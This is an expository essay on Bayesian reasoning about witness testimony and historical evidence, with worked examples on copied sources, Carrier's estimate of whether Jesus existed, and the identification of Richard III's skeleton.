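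Prevost and Lhuilier asked when the gain from agreement outweighs the loss from retelling. They imagined two independent chains of two people each, and assumed that any false link makes the final report false. The gain and the loss balance when each person is right about five times in six. If each is right nine times in ten, a report on which both chains agree deserves a credence of 0.95, and repeating the pattern with more people strengthens it indefinitely. If each is right only eight times in ten, the report deserves 0.76, and repeating the pattern weakens it. They admitted that no real tradition is so regular, but they put Caesar's victory over Pompey close to the balance point, since it seemed to them to have lost little or no credibility with time. They put a thermometer reading heard at third or fourth hand well below that point.

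### Two bad memories for a telephone number

The ratios grow much faster when a claim has many possible contents. Tucker imagines a man who recommends a restaurant but cannot remember its telephone number. When pressed, he guesses seven digits and warns that they are probably wrong. His dinner companion, who could not have overheard him, then guesses the same seven digits.

Suppose each guess is right one time in a hundred, and wrong guesses are spread evenly over ten million numbers. After the first guess, the number deserves a credence of 0.01. After the second, it deserves 0.999. There is one chance in 10,000 that both guesses are right, and only about one in ten million that both are wrong and happen to match. (Tucker squares the one in ten million, but that would be the chance of both people hitting on a number chosen beforehand.)

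Tucker adds that the listener must still rule out a practical joke, or the possibility that both diners were unconsciously repeating another number, such as their hotel's. A one-in-a-thousand chance that both were repeating the hotel's number lowers the credence from 0.999 to about 0.09.

### Ten witnesses who may have copied

The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no reports. Let each witness report the claim with probability 5/6 if it is true and 1/6 if it is false. Allow a 10 per cent chance that they all copied one source, which is itself right five times in six. The probability that all n of them report the claim is then

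if it is true: 0.9 × (5/6)ⁿ + 0.1 × 5/6

if it is false: 0.9 × (1/6)ⁿ + 0.1 × 1/6

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The last column below starts from an even prior for the claim.

| Agreeing witnesses | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of copying | Credence that they copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 625 | 30 | 0.19 |
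| 10 | 9,765,625 | 14 | 0.41 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 6.4 | 0.81 |
| 50 | about 10³⁵ | 5.0 | 0.999 |

The ratio peaks at four witnesses and then falls towards 5, the value for a single source. Ten independent witnesses of this quality would all be right only about 16 per cent of the time, whereas ten copies of one source would always agree. Copying therefore becomes the better explanation of agreement as the number of agreeing witnesses grows.

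An eleventh witness would therefore slightly weaken the evidence. Research into where the ten got their information could strengthen it greatly. If the research reduced the chance of copying from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, their ratio would rise from 14 to about 100.

A single dissenting report would strengthen the case even more. Copies cannot disagree in this model, so if nine reports are in favour and one is against, nobody copied, and the ratio jumps to 390,625. Real copyists alter things, so real disagreement is much less conclusive. Still, if two accounts of a battle differ about the weather, a historian has some reason to think they are independent.

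People seem to find these judgements difficult. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* reports that people who had to combine a large amount of evidence in their heads sometimes counted redundant testimony twice, and even treated contradictory testimony as support. By contrast, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, found that people consistently gave corroborating reports too little weight. The same person could easily make both mistakes, giving too little weight to a second independent witness and too much to repeated copies of one report.

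### When the evidence is too good to be true

Sources can also be wrong for the same reason without having copied one another. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical Roman pot, dug up in Britain and equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1 per cent of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, the credence that the pot is British peaks at about 0.95 after five tests. It then falls back towards 0.5, because a long run of positives makes it more likely that the pot came from one of those workshops.

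Here the credence settles at the prior, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, whereas the limit for the copied reports was a ratio of 5. The limits differ because a copied source still has some connection with the event, while tests on a contaminated pot give no evidence of where it was made. If 80 per cent of contaminated pots were British, the credence would settle at 0.8 instead.

The same paper applies the calculation to police identity parades. Gunn and colleagues assume, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. In a biased parade, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, witnesses pick him 90 per cent of the time whether he is guilty or not. If 1 per cent of parades are biased and the prior probability of guilt is one half, the credence in guilt peaks after three unanimous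 witnesses and never reaches 0.95. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Under ancient Jewish law, 23 judges heard most capital cases, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule made statistical sense. They borrow error rates from research on juries and suppose that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95 per cent of the time. If one trial in a hundred is biased, a vote of 17 to 6 gives a credence in guilt above 0.9999, while a vote of 23 to 0 gives only about 0.59. The calculation assumes that judges in a fair trial vote independently, though Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real judges talked to one another. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court must delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding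 new points for the defence. The calculation shows that the rule could have been useful, but it is weak evidence of the rabbis' reasons for it.

Their last case involves no witnesses. Cryptographers test whether a large number is prime by running a check that a non-prime passes at most one time in four, and repeating it until the chance of error is 2⁻¹²⁸. But over a month, a memory fault has about a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance of making the program call every number prime. That chance is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate, and repeating the check on the same computer cannot reduce it.

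### Tucker's three stages

Historians can rarely quantify the chance of copying in advance, so they have to work it out from the sources. As Canals Riera explains, Tucker's 2025 book divides this work into three stages. Historians first show that the sources are more likely to have a common origin than separate ones. They then reconstruct the channels that carried information from that origin to the surviving evidence. Finally, they infer what the origin was like.

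The first stage doesn't settle whether the common origin is the event itself, a rumour or a novel. Tucker's 2020 essay illustrates this stage with students who hand in nearly identical essays. Such similarity would be very unlikely if they had worked separately from different material, so the essays have a common origin. Identical answers in a mathematics exam would be much less suspicious, because each question has one best answer that students can reach on their own.

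At the second stage, the teacher asks how the essays are connected. Perhaps the students each copied the same encyclopaedia article separately, or they all copied one classmate. They might also have used the same few books or written the essays together. The answer determines what the teacher can achieve at the third stage. If the students copied the article separately, the teacher could reconstruct it quite well even if it were lost, because one student's slip would not appear in the other essays. If they all copied one classmate, his slips would appear in every essay, so all thirty would be no more useful than his alone.

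Tucker distinguishes between transmitting knowledge and generating it. A single source can only pass on what its author knew, but independent sources can together produce knowledge that none of their authors had, as with the two diners, neither of whom knew the restaurant's number. He considers treating dependent sources as independent a standard fallacy of historical reasoning.

The three stages are a sensible order of work, but Plantinga's warning against treating a probable step as certain applies to them too. Someone who forgets the 10 per cent chance of copying after the second stage will give the ten witnesses a ratio of nearly ten million instead of 14. The witnesses' agreement is evidence about both whether they copied and whether the claim is true, so the two questions have to be judged together.

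### Signs of copying in the first three Gospels

The best signs of copying are features that two authors would be unlikely to produce independently. Shared mistakes are the classic example. Tucker compares them to the useless leftovers that Darwin found in living things, such as the finger bones inside a whale's flipper. A useless feature suggests common descent because it is less likely than a useful one to arise twice. Long stretches of identical wording also suggest copying, especially where many other words would have worked as well. So does a shared order of events that is not chronological. A sudden change of vocabulary, or a passage that does not fit its surroundings, can show that an author has inserted someone else's text.

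We have to compare all these signs with what independent witnesses would produce anyway. Two people who saw the same shipwreck will agree that the ship sank, and may well both mention the storm.

The Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories about Jesus, often in the same Greek words, although he probably spoke mainly Aramaic. Separate translators would have varied more. In the story of a paralysed man, all three interrupt Jesus's sentence to his critics at the same point to explain that he is now speaking to the man. Mark and Matthew both tell of John the Baptist's execution in a flashback, when Herod hears about Jesus. Both also interrupt a long speech by Jesus with the same aside to "the reader", which would be strange if they were drawing only on what people remembered hearing.

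With invented numbers, the comparison between Mark and Matthew might look like this:

| What Matthew shares with Mark | Probability if one copied | Probability if neither copied | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known saying | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| A story told out of sequence at the same point | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 |
| A sentence broken off at the same point | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 |

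Multiplying these gives 48,000, which would raise a prior of 0.1 for copying to above 0.999. The multiplication assumes that the three signs are independent, which they would not be if both writers had memorised the same fixed oral account. But that account would also be a shared source, so a historian counting witnesses would reach nearly the same result.

A mistake can reveal who copied whom. Herod Antipas was a tetrarch, a lower rank than king, but Mark calls him a king. Matthew correctly introduces him as the tetrarch but later in the same story calls him "the king". The New Testament scholar Mark Goodacre attributes slips like this to fatigue, where an editor corrects his source at first and later falls back into its wording. The pattern is much harder to explain if Mark copied Matthew.

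Most scholars conclude that Matthew and Luke both used Mark. They disagree about the origin of some two hundred verses that Matthew and Luke share but Mark lacks. Many trace these to a lost source called Q, while others, including Goodacre, think Luke copied them from Matthew.

Suppose a story appears in all three Gospels and each account alone would have a likelihood ratio of 5. If the accounts were independent, their combined ratio would be 125. If there is a 0.95 probability that Matthew and Luke took the story from Mark, the combined ratio is only about 5.2. The copying is not evidence that the story is false, since Mark's account still counts for as much as before. A story that Matthew or Luke got from somewhere else needs its own assessment, so the number of independent sources can change from one passage to the next. The number of independent sources also matters to the dispute over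 whether Jesus existed.

### Did Napoleon exist?

Anyone determined to find dependence can find it nearly everywhere. The English clergyman Richard Whately satirised this in *Historic Doubts Relative To Napoleon Buonaparte* (1819), published while Napoleon was still alive. He pretends to apply Hume's standards for miracle reports to the emperor and concludes that a careful sceptic should doubt Napoleon ever lived.

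His case starts with the newspapers, where most people got their information. They copied more than three quarters of their news from one another and relied on unnamed correspondents for the rest. Editors had an interest in the story because it sold papers, and governments of either party had one because fear of Napoleon helped them collect taxes. The reports also contradicted one another. In some, Napoleon led the charge across the bridge at Lodi, while in others he stayed safe in the rear. Accounts of Waterloo differed by three or four hours on when the battle began, even though it began with cannon fire.

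Whately grants that people went to Plymouth, rowed out to a warship and saw a man in a cocked hat, but they had to be told that he was Napoleon. Soldiers could show their scars, but Whately argues that these proved only that they had fought somebody. He suggests that "Buona parte" may have been a nickname for the good part of the French army, which the public mistook for a man's name.

Whately's real target was readers who rejected the Gospel miracles by such arguments but readily believed in Napoleon. He wrote that if they could not bring themselves to doubt Napoleon's existence, they should give up that way of reasoning altogether.

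Several of Whately's observations are correct. Newspapers that copy one another should count as few witnesses. He also anticipates the objection that friends and enemies who argued over Napoleon's character all took his existence for granted. He answers that everyone may take something for granted without anyone having checked it. King Charles II is supposed to have asked the Royal Society why a live fish adds no weight to a bowl of water when a dead one does. The members debated ingenious explanations for a long time before anyone thought of weighing the bowl.

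Whately's sceptic dismisses the newspapers with one explanation, the man at Plymouth with another and the scars with a third. The mistake is to treat them separately, without working out how probable it is that all three explanations are true together. Let c be the probability that some fabrication would have produced all the evidence if Napoleon had never existed. The likelihood ratio for his existence then cannot exceed 1/c. Another newspaper leaves c about the same, because whoever deceived fifty editors would probably have deceived one more. A different kind of evidence lowers c, because the fabricator would have had to produce that too.

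Suppose the chance that someone could plant an invented emperor in all the newspapers was 0.01. Historians now also have the state papers of Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose governments had no wish to record defeats that never happened. They have coins, a legal code and letters in his handwriting. In 2001 workers in Vilnius found a mass grave of thousands of soldiers from the retreat from Moscow. If the conspirators had a 0.01 chance of forging each of these three further groups of evidence, given that they had already forged everything before it, then c is 10⁻⁸. The upper limit on the ratio rises from 100 to 100 million. The sceptic needs every part of the conspiracy to have succeeded, so Plantinga's dwindling probabilities count against the sceptic here.

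Holocaust denial requires belief in a conspiracy of this kind. *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* points out that deniers must imagine a Western plot that built the remains of the camps, forged the German bureaucracy's files and the eyewitness accounts, and found people to play the survivors. No single motive or skill would produce all of this evidence.

The same article uses variety to judge agreement among historians. Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing historians agree that the Holocaust happened, and no bias common to all of them would explain their agreement. The deniers are Nazis or Nazi sympathisers, so a shared bias explains their agreement well. Likewise, the nineteenth-century scholars who defended forged national epics were fervent nationalists of the nation concerned. Tomáš Masaryk's opposition to the forged Czech poems carried extra weight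 because he led the Czech national movement and had a strong reason to want them to be genuine.

Whately seems to have recognised most of this. He remarks in his preface that people often believe something for good reasons but give the wrong ones when challenged. His readers named the newspapers because they had read about Napoleon there, but they had also paid taxes for the wars and had neighbours who had fought in them. His demand for a single standard is fair, and a Bayesian can meet it by applying the same calculation to claims about emperors and claims about miracles. The results will differ if one claim has left many kinds of trace and the other survives in a few related texts.

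Variety in the evidence strengthens only the claims that the different traces all support. A mass grave in Vilnius and a Prussian state paper both make it more probable that Napoleon led an army into Russia, but neither helps to settle who led the charge at Lodi. For that question, a historian has only a handful of accounts, whose writers may have read one another.

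## Where to start: prior probabilities and the dispute over whether Jesus existed

So many kinds of evidence point to Napoleon that even a reader who began with a very low prior would have to conclude that he existed. Most people named in ancient texts left far less evidence, and for some of them the choice of prior determines the conclusion.

A prior for "this named person existed" usually comes from a *reference class*, a group of similar people, and is based on the share of them who were real. Nearly every official or general whom a sober chronicler names from his own lifetime existed. Founders of religions are a mixed group. Nobody seriously doubts that Mani or Joseph Smith existed, many scholars doubt that Laozi did, and Orpheus, whom some Greeks revered as the founder of their rites, is probably a legend. Hardly any hero of Greek myth is likely to have existed.

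The priors below are rough guesses, and 0.9 is cautious for a chronicle. A credence of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, so dividing 99 by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.99 in each case.

| Reference class | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 0.99 | Posterior after a ratio of 10 | Posterior after a ratio of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in a sober chronicle | 0.9 | 11 | 0.989 | 0.9999 |
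| Founder of a religion | 0.5 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.9995 |
| Hero of legend | 0.05 | 1,881 | 0.34 | 0.991 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2,000 therefore raises all three probabilities above 0.99. Five independent witnesses with a ratio of 5 each would be enough. With a total ratio of only 10, historians who chose different reference classes would still disagree about whether the person probably existed.

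The same person can belong to several classes. Legends made Alexander the Great the son of a god, but he also led armies through places where people kept records, and generals of that kind nearly always existed. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. This is hard to do in ancient history, because a class narrow enough to fit someone well may have no other members. Whichever class the historian picks, the facts that put the person in it have already affected the prior, so the historian must not count them again as evidence.

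### When the starting point stops mattering

Efraim Wallach, whose formula for unsuccessful searches appeared earlier, modelled a real dispute in *Bayesian representation of a prolonged archaeological debate* (2016). Archaeologists argued for most of the twentieth century about how Israel emerged in Canaan around 1200 BCE, and they proposed four main explanations:

- Conquest: Israelite tribes took the land in a short campaign, roughly as the Book of Joshua describes.
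- Immigration: nomads from the eastern desert settled there gradually and fought the cities later.
- Revolt: poor Canaanites broke away from their rulers and attacked the cities.
- Local origin: people already living in Canaan moved into the hills as Egyptian rule collapsed.

Wallach chose 24 results from 1929 to 1985 that had influenced the debate. He compared two explanations at a time, starting with the dominant one 100 times as probable as its rival, and updated the odds after each result. He kept the likelihood ratios moderate, at 10 for strong evidence, 3 for substantial evidence and 1.5 for slight evidence. He judged strength partly by how hard scholars had to work to explain a result away.

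In the first comparison, burnt layers at two Canaanite cities raised the odds for Conquest over Immigration from 100 to 10,000 by 1930. Then excavators found that several cities in the conquest story, including Ai, had been empty at the time, and by the early 1960s the odds had fallen to 2. Surveys of the hill country found hundreds of small unwalled villages that the Bible barely mentions. The odds fell below 1 in 1967 and ended at 0.000004. Wallach notes that archaeologists changed their minds at about the same time.

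Together, the 24 results favour Immigration over Conquest by about 25 million to 1, so it hardly matters whether a scholar started with odds of 100 to 1 or 10,000 to 1. Immigration also ended up more probable than Revolt, and would have done so even if Revolt had started 100 times as probable.

The comparison between Immigration and local origin was much less stable. Immigration began 100 times as probable as local origin and ended 0.0006 times as probable. But this assumes that the hill villages date from the twelfth century BCE, as most archaeologists think. Two distinguished archaeologists, Yohanan Aharoni and Adam Zertal, disagreed about the age of some of the pottery and dated the villages earlier. If each survey slightly supports Immigration instead of counting against it, Immigration ends about 1,150 times as probable as local origin, a change by a factor of nearly two million.

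Wallach also counted nine surveys as separate pieces of evidence. He defends this on the grounds that textbooks do the same and that one survey alone could mislead. But a mistake in dating this kind of pottery would affect all nine. If they count as a single piece of evidence, Immigration is still favored by about 9 to 1.

Nobody proposed the local-origin explanation in its present form until the 1990s, when all 24 results were already known. Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it can't raise the credence of an explanation that nobody has thought of. Wallach therefore only compares pairs of explanations and gives none an absolute probability.

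Priors lost their importance in the first two comparisons because the evidence was plentiful and the scholars largely agreed about what the excavators had found. The dispute over Jesus involves much less evidence, and the two sides interpret the most important sentences differently.

### Why nearly all scholars think Jesus existed

Nearly all specialists, religious or not, hold that Jesus was a real man who lived in first-century Palestine and died by crucifixion. McGrath, in *Did Jesus Die in Outer Space?*, calls this a "hard-earned and intensely-researched consensus". Even Raphael Lataster, who argues in The Bible and Interpretation's *Questioning Jesus' Historicity* that agnosticism is "more than reasonable", grants that most secular New Testament scholars think Jesus certainly existed.

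The earliest evidence is the letters of Paul, who wrote within about 25 years of the crucifixion. He says that Jesus was born of a woman, descended from David and crucified. Paul never met Jesus during Jesus's lifetime, but in his letter to the Galatians he recalls staying with Peter in Jerusalem for fifteen days and meeting "James, the Lord's brother".

The Gospel of Mark was written about forty years after the crucifixion, and Matthew and Luke drew heavily on it, so the three are not independent. The Jewish historian Josephus, writing around 93 CE, reports that a high priest had James, the brother of "Jesus who was called Christ", stoned to death. Josephus came from Jerusalem and was about 25 when James died. Most scholars accept this passage as authentic but think that Christian copyists altered a longer one about Jesus in the same book. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote around 116 CE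 that Pontius Pilate had executed Christ, though he may only have been repeating what Christians said.

If Jesus never lived, both Paul's meeting with James and Josephus's report need another explanation. Christians could have called James "the Lord's brother" as a religious title, which Josephus then took literally. That would account for both, but it would mean Josephus was wrong about a well-known man from his own city.

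### Carrier's calculation

Richard Carrier's *On the Historicity of Jesus* (2014) is the best-known attempt to calculate the probability that a particular person existed. It compares two hypotheses, one of which is that Jesus existed. For that to be true, Carrier requires only that a man of that name had followers who continued as a movement after his death, that some of them said the authorities had executed him, and that some soon worshipped him as divine. This is a *minimal existence claim*, the weakest statement that, if true, would mean the person existed. Carrier keeps it weak because every added detail, such as a baptism by John, can only lower the probability.

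His rival hypothesis comes from the writer Earl Doherty. On this view, the first Christians knew Jesus only through visions and scripture, and believed he was a heavenly being who took on flesh, died and rose again in the heavens. A lifetime later, writers placed him in Judea, and their version became the accepted one.

Carrier bases his prior probability that Jesus existed on a pattern that Otto Rank and Lord Raglan found in hero stories, with features such as a virgin mother, an attempt on the child's life and a mysterious death. He counts fifteen ancient figures with more than half of these features, including Jesus, Moses, Hercules, Romulus and Osiris. He thinks none of the fourteen besides Jesus existed. His low prior for Jesus is 1 in 16, which matches the formula 1 / (n + 2) from Palonen's black balls when n is 14. His high prior is 1 in 3, which he considers the most generous reasonable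 estimate.

Carrier has since published a walk-through of the upper bound. Ratios below 1 count against Jesus's existence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Writings outside the Bible, including two traditions that date Jesus a century apart | 0.46 |
| Acts, where Pilate and Jesus's family disappear from the story and Paul's trial speeches omit the recent execution | 0.72 |
| The Gospels, apart from the hero pattern | 1 |
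| Silences in the letters, including creeds that mention no life on earth | 0.36 |
| Paul on Jesus's birth from a woman | 2 |
| Paul on the seed of David | 2 |
| Paul on the brothers of the Lord | 2 |
| All together | 0.96 |

With prior odds of 1 to 2, the posterior odds are about 0.48 and the credence is 0.32. This is very close to the prior probability of 0.33 because the evidence almost cancels out.

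Carrier's lower bound is about 1 in 12,000, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 1/800 if the prior is 1 in 16. In *Jesus Mythicism and Historical Knowledge, Part 1*, Godfrey (2024) quotes Carrier's summary of the range as "about a 0% to 33% chance". Carrier regards the upper figure as his main conclusion because he considers anything higher unreasonable.

Carrier says his 2025 book, *The Obsolete Paradigm of a Historical Jesus*, explains the method's reasoning in the simplest terms he can manage and adds more fully worked examples. Since 2012, his work has also relied more on the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which he finds easier to teach. He reports that nearly fifty experts now take doubts about Jesus's existence seriously, though they don't necessarily share those doubts.

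### Is the hero class the right one?

Gullotta (2017), in *On Richard Carrier's Doubts*, praised Carrier's book as rigorous but found its thesis implausible. He asked why Carrier had chosen the Rank–Raglan class at all and accused him of rewording the criteria to make Jesus fit better. Carrier replies that he chose the class because it is specific enough to rule out coincidence and has more members than any comparable class. He adds that his broader wording should have let more real people into the class, which would have weakened his case. He also argues that even a list of criteria he had made up himself would reveal a correlation if it picked out fifteen figures, none of whom had existed.

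That would be true if Raglan had not drawn his pattern from the stories of traditional heroes, who naturally fit it. The scale also gives points for royal birth and becoming king, so Tsar Nicholas II scores high, while Harry Potter scores lower. A fair test would score a broad sample of real and legendary people. Kamil Gregor, Brian Blais and Chrissy Hansen (2025) added more figures from after the tenth century BCE and found that many real people qualify. On their numbers, the probability that Jesus existed rises from 33 to 99 per cent. Carrier calls Gregor's criticism error-prone.

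Gullotta also observed that Paul's letters give Jesus only a few of the heroic features. Carrier agrees and thinks writers added the rest later. By his count, Jesus has 14 features in Mark and 20 within another decade or two. He considers the timing irrelevant, because people who end up with that many features tend not to have existed.

But the timing seems relevant. Moses, Hercules and Romulus belong to a distant past, while Mark's story takes place about forty years before he wrote it. Tim Hendrix, a mathematician who criticized the book, suggested using a class of recent people instead. Carrier answers that no other recent person has so many of the features, so there is no data for such a class. He adds that people can invent a recent figure quickly, as with Ned Ludd, the supposed leader of English machine-breakers, and John Frum, whom islanders in the South Pacific expect to return. These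 cases show that quick invention is possible, but not how common it is compared with legends growing around a real person.

Carrier compares the class to a hat with fifteen beans, fourteen of them known to be black. Anyone drawing at random should expect a black bean. But if the fifteenth bean is visibly different in a way that might affect its colour, the other fourteen are a poor guide.

Carrier accepts that Jesus also belongs to a class of messianic leaders in Josephus who modelled themselves on the biblical Joshua. Those men probably existed, but he prefers the hero class because nobody knows how many people who belong to both classes were real. His preference is partly justified, since historians believe these leaders existed mainly because Josephus wrote about them, and a mention in Josephus is a separate piece of evidence. Still, a lack of data on the overlap is no reason to take the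 frequency from the hero class alone.

Carrier points out that one can also start at 0.5 and treat the hero features as evidence. His upper prior then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and his lower prior to one of 1/15. This puts the disagreement more clearly. Hendrix thinks followers could easily have attached these features to a real teacher, while Carrier thinks this almost never happened.

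### What Paul meant by "brother of the Lord"

Gullotta takes Paul's statements about Jesus's birth, ancestry and humanity to describe a man on earth. Carrier replies that a heavenly being who took on flesh would also have been human for a time. He reads "born of a woman" in Galatians as allegory, because Paul later treats two mothers, Hagar and Sarah, as allegories in the same letter. He also notes that the verb there is not Paul's usual one for birth but one Paul uses elsewhere for the making of Adam. Gullotta points out that other ancient writers used it for ordinary births. Carrier thinks Paul's own habits matter more, though there are few examples to judge them by. The same sentence in Galatians says that Jesus was born "under the law", which fits a Jewish man more easily than a body made in the heavens.

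Carrier and Gullotta also disagree about the crucifixion. Paul blames "the rulers of this age", whom Carrier takes to be demons. Gullotta points out that Paul uses the same word for human rulers in Romans. Carrier answers that the rulers in Romans carry out God's will, whereas these rulers would have obstructed it if they had understood it. He considers the passage undecidable and gives it no weight. Gullotta finds the execution of a messianic claimant far more likely than a crucifixion by demons, because the Romans crucified people so often in Palestine. Carrier cites the Sumerian goddess Inanna, whose killers hung her corpse from a nail, to show that worshippers could invent a humiliating death. The example weakens the argument that nobody would have made up a crucified saviour, but a Roman execution is still a much more ordinary event.

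The sentence about James is harder to explain away. *Jesus Mythicism 2* (2018), on the blog History for Atheists, argues that almost everyone who doubts Jesus's existence has to admit that Paul met James, so they must show that "brother" does not mean sibling. Carrier notes that Paul considered all baptized Christians brothers of Jesus. He thinks "brother of the Lord" was the full form of the title and that Paul used it to distinguish ordinary Christians from apostles. On this reading, Paul's sentence resembles "I met the Pope, and a Christian named John".

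Gullotta asks why Paul would single out James in this way if James was not Jesus's brother, and notes that Paul later describes a James as a "pillar" of the church. Carrier replies that the "pillar" was a different James. This is possible, but Paul gives no sign that he means a different man.

The probabilities here are invented for illustration. If Jesus existed, the probability that he had a brother whom Paul met and mentioned in a surviving letter might be 0.3. If Jesus never existed, "brother of the Lord" must have been a title for ordinary Christians, with a probability of perhaps 0.1, and Paul must have used this rare title for someone he met in Jerusalem, with a probability of perhaps 0.15. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 / 0.015 = 20. Someone who considers the title practically certain would replace the 0.1 with 1 and get a ratio of 2, which is Carrier's figure. The disagreement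 is therefore about whether Christians used this phrase for one another. Paul constantly calls believers "brothers", but he uses the full phrase only twice, and the literal meaning fits both times.

### Hendrix and Tucker on the method

Hendrix objected that small errors in many estimates multiply, and that the final result could be wrong by a factor of five or even twenty. The upper bound uses twelve ratios other than 1. If each should be 20 per cent higher, the posterior odds rise about ninefold and the credence rises from 0.32 to 0.81. If each should be lower by the same factor, the credence falls to 0.05.

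Carrier replies that he has deliberately favoured Jesus's existence in every estimate, so correcting his errors would only lower the final probability. This argument works if every estimate is generous. But a historian who gives the James passage a ratio of 20 will not accept 2 as generous, so for that historian Carrier's final figure is not an upper bound.

Hendrix also complained that Carrier's two hypotheses leave out other possibilities, such as Jesus having begun as a political fiction rather than as a heavenly being. Carrier had acknowledged this in the book, but he gives the alternatives a combined prior below 0.1 per cent. He adds that making the myth hypothesis more specific does not make Jesus more likely to have existed. If existence and non-existence each start at 0.5, splitting non-existence into two versions at 0.25 leaves existence at 0.5.

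Carrier's arithmetic is correct, but the split still matters once the evidence is considered. He assumes that the silences in the sources are fully expected if Jesus was a myth, and this depends on the heavenly version of the hypothesis. If that version makes up only half the probability that Jesus did not exist, and the other half explains the silences no better than a real Jesus would, the credence in his existence rises from 0.32 to 0.46, with everything else unchanged. Carrier defends relying almost entirely on the heavenly version by citing gods such as Osiris, whom insiders placed in the heavens and popular stories placed on earth. The New Testament scholar Larry Hurtado denied that worshippers had turned such gods from heavenly beings into people on earth.

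In 2016, Tucker reviewed Carrier's earlier book on method, *Proving History* (2012), before reading the calculation about Jesus. According to Carrier, Tucker supports using Bayesian methods in the field but doubts that they will settle its disagreements, and he takes no side on whether Jesus existed. His review therefore does not endorse the figure of 0.32. Carrier replies that Tucker's suggested improvements were already in *Proving History* or its sequel.

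### Changing one input at a time

Each row below starts from Carrier's upper bound and changes a single assumption.

| Change | Credence that Jesus existed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Prior of 1 in 16 | 0.06 |
| Prior of 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Prior of 0.9 | 0.90 |
| "Brother of the Lord" has a ratio of 1 | 0.19 |
| "Brother of the Lord" has a ratio of 20 | 0.83 |
| Silences in the letters have a combined ratio of 0.6 | 0.44 |
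| Acts and writings outside the Bible have a ratio of 1 | 0.59 |

(Carrier gives about 66 per cent for the case in the last row, but his fractions multiply to odds of 288 to 200, which is 59 per cent.)

The prior and the James passage have the largest effects. Each silence matters less, but there are many, and Carrier multiplies them as if they were independent. Several could have the same explanation, because Paul was writing to settle quarrels in congregations that had already heard about Jesus and may have had little reason to retell Jesus's life. If so, Paul's omission of Jesus's deeds and the content of his creeds are closely related and should not count twice, and his silence is weak evidence, like Pliny's about Pompeii.

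No single change in the table brings the credence to 0.99. Scholars who consider Jesus's existence practically certain disagree with Carrier on several inputs. Suppose one of them starts with a prior of 0.5, treats all the silences as neutral, and gives the James passage a ratio of 20 and Paul's statements about the woman and David a ratio of 3 each. The combined ratio is 180 and the credence is 0.994, without counting Josephus. With the same ratios and Carrier's lowest prior of 1 in 16, the credence is still 0.92.

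## How far to trust a very high probability

In the last few calculations, the credence that Jesus existed ranged from 0.06 to above 0.99, depending on the inputs. The published probability that a skeleton dug up in Leicester in 2012 is King Richard III's is at least 0.999994, which leaves at most about a six in a million chance that it is someone else's. People get much simpler arguments wrong far more often than that, so anyone using the figure has to consider how likely the calculation itself is to be wrong.

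### The skeleton in Leicester

Richard III died at the Battle of Bosworth on 22 August 1485, aged 32. According to historical records, his body was taken back to Leicester and buried in the church of the Grey Friars. Henry VIII closed the friary in 1538, most of the buildings came down, and nobody kept track of the grave. In September 2012, archaeologists digging at the presumed site of the friary found a man's skeleton.

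In *Identification of the remains of King Richard III* (2014), King, Gonzalez Fortes and colleagues compared the hypotheses that the skeleton is Richard's and that it is someone else's. They set the prior at the point when the diggers had recognised a human skeleton but nobody had assessed its age, sex or injuries, so the prior took account of the location and type of grave. They judged that a reasonable prior probability that the skeleton was Richard's lay between 1 in 40, for a sceptic, and 1 in 2.

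| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Radiocarbon date between 1456 and 1530 | 1.84 |
| Male, aged 30 to 34 | 5.25 |
| Severe curvature of the spine | 212 |
| Wounds from around the time of death | 42 |
| All non-genetic evidence | 85,000 |
| Y chromosome differs from that of male-line relatives | 0.16 |
| Mitochondrial DNA matches a female-line relative | 478 |
| All genetic evidence | 79 |
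| Everything | 6.7 million |

(Multiplying the rounded figures gives slightly different totals.)

The spine is the strongest non-genetic evidence. Someone in Richard's lifetime recorded that one of his shoulders was higher than the other. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, can cause this, and so can two much rarer conditions. King and colleagues put the probability of scoliosis at 0.90 if the description was right, then multiplied by 0.95 to allow for the chance that it was wrong, which gives 0.855. Their ratio of 212 implies that they expected scoliosis in only about one in 250 other skeletons.

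Mitochondrial DNA passes from a mother to her children. The team traced an unbroken female line from Richard's sister, Anne of York, to a living man named Michael Ibsen, and his sequence matched the skeleton's perfectly. If the skeleton is Richard's, the probability of no mutation over the 19 steps between them is 0.52. If it is someone else's, the match is a coincidence, and its probability depends on how common the sequence is. Nobody in a British database of about 1,800 people had this sequence, but the team used a frequency of 2 in 1,832 to avoid exaggerating its rarity.

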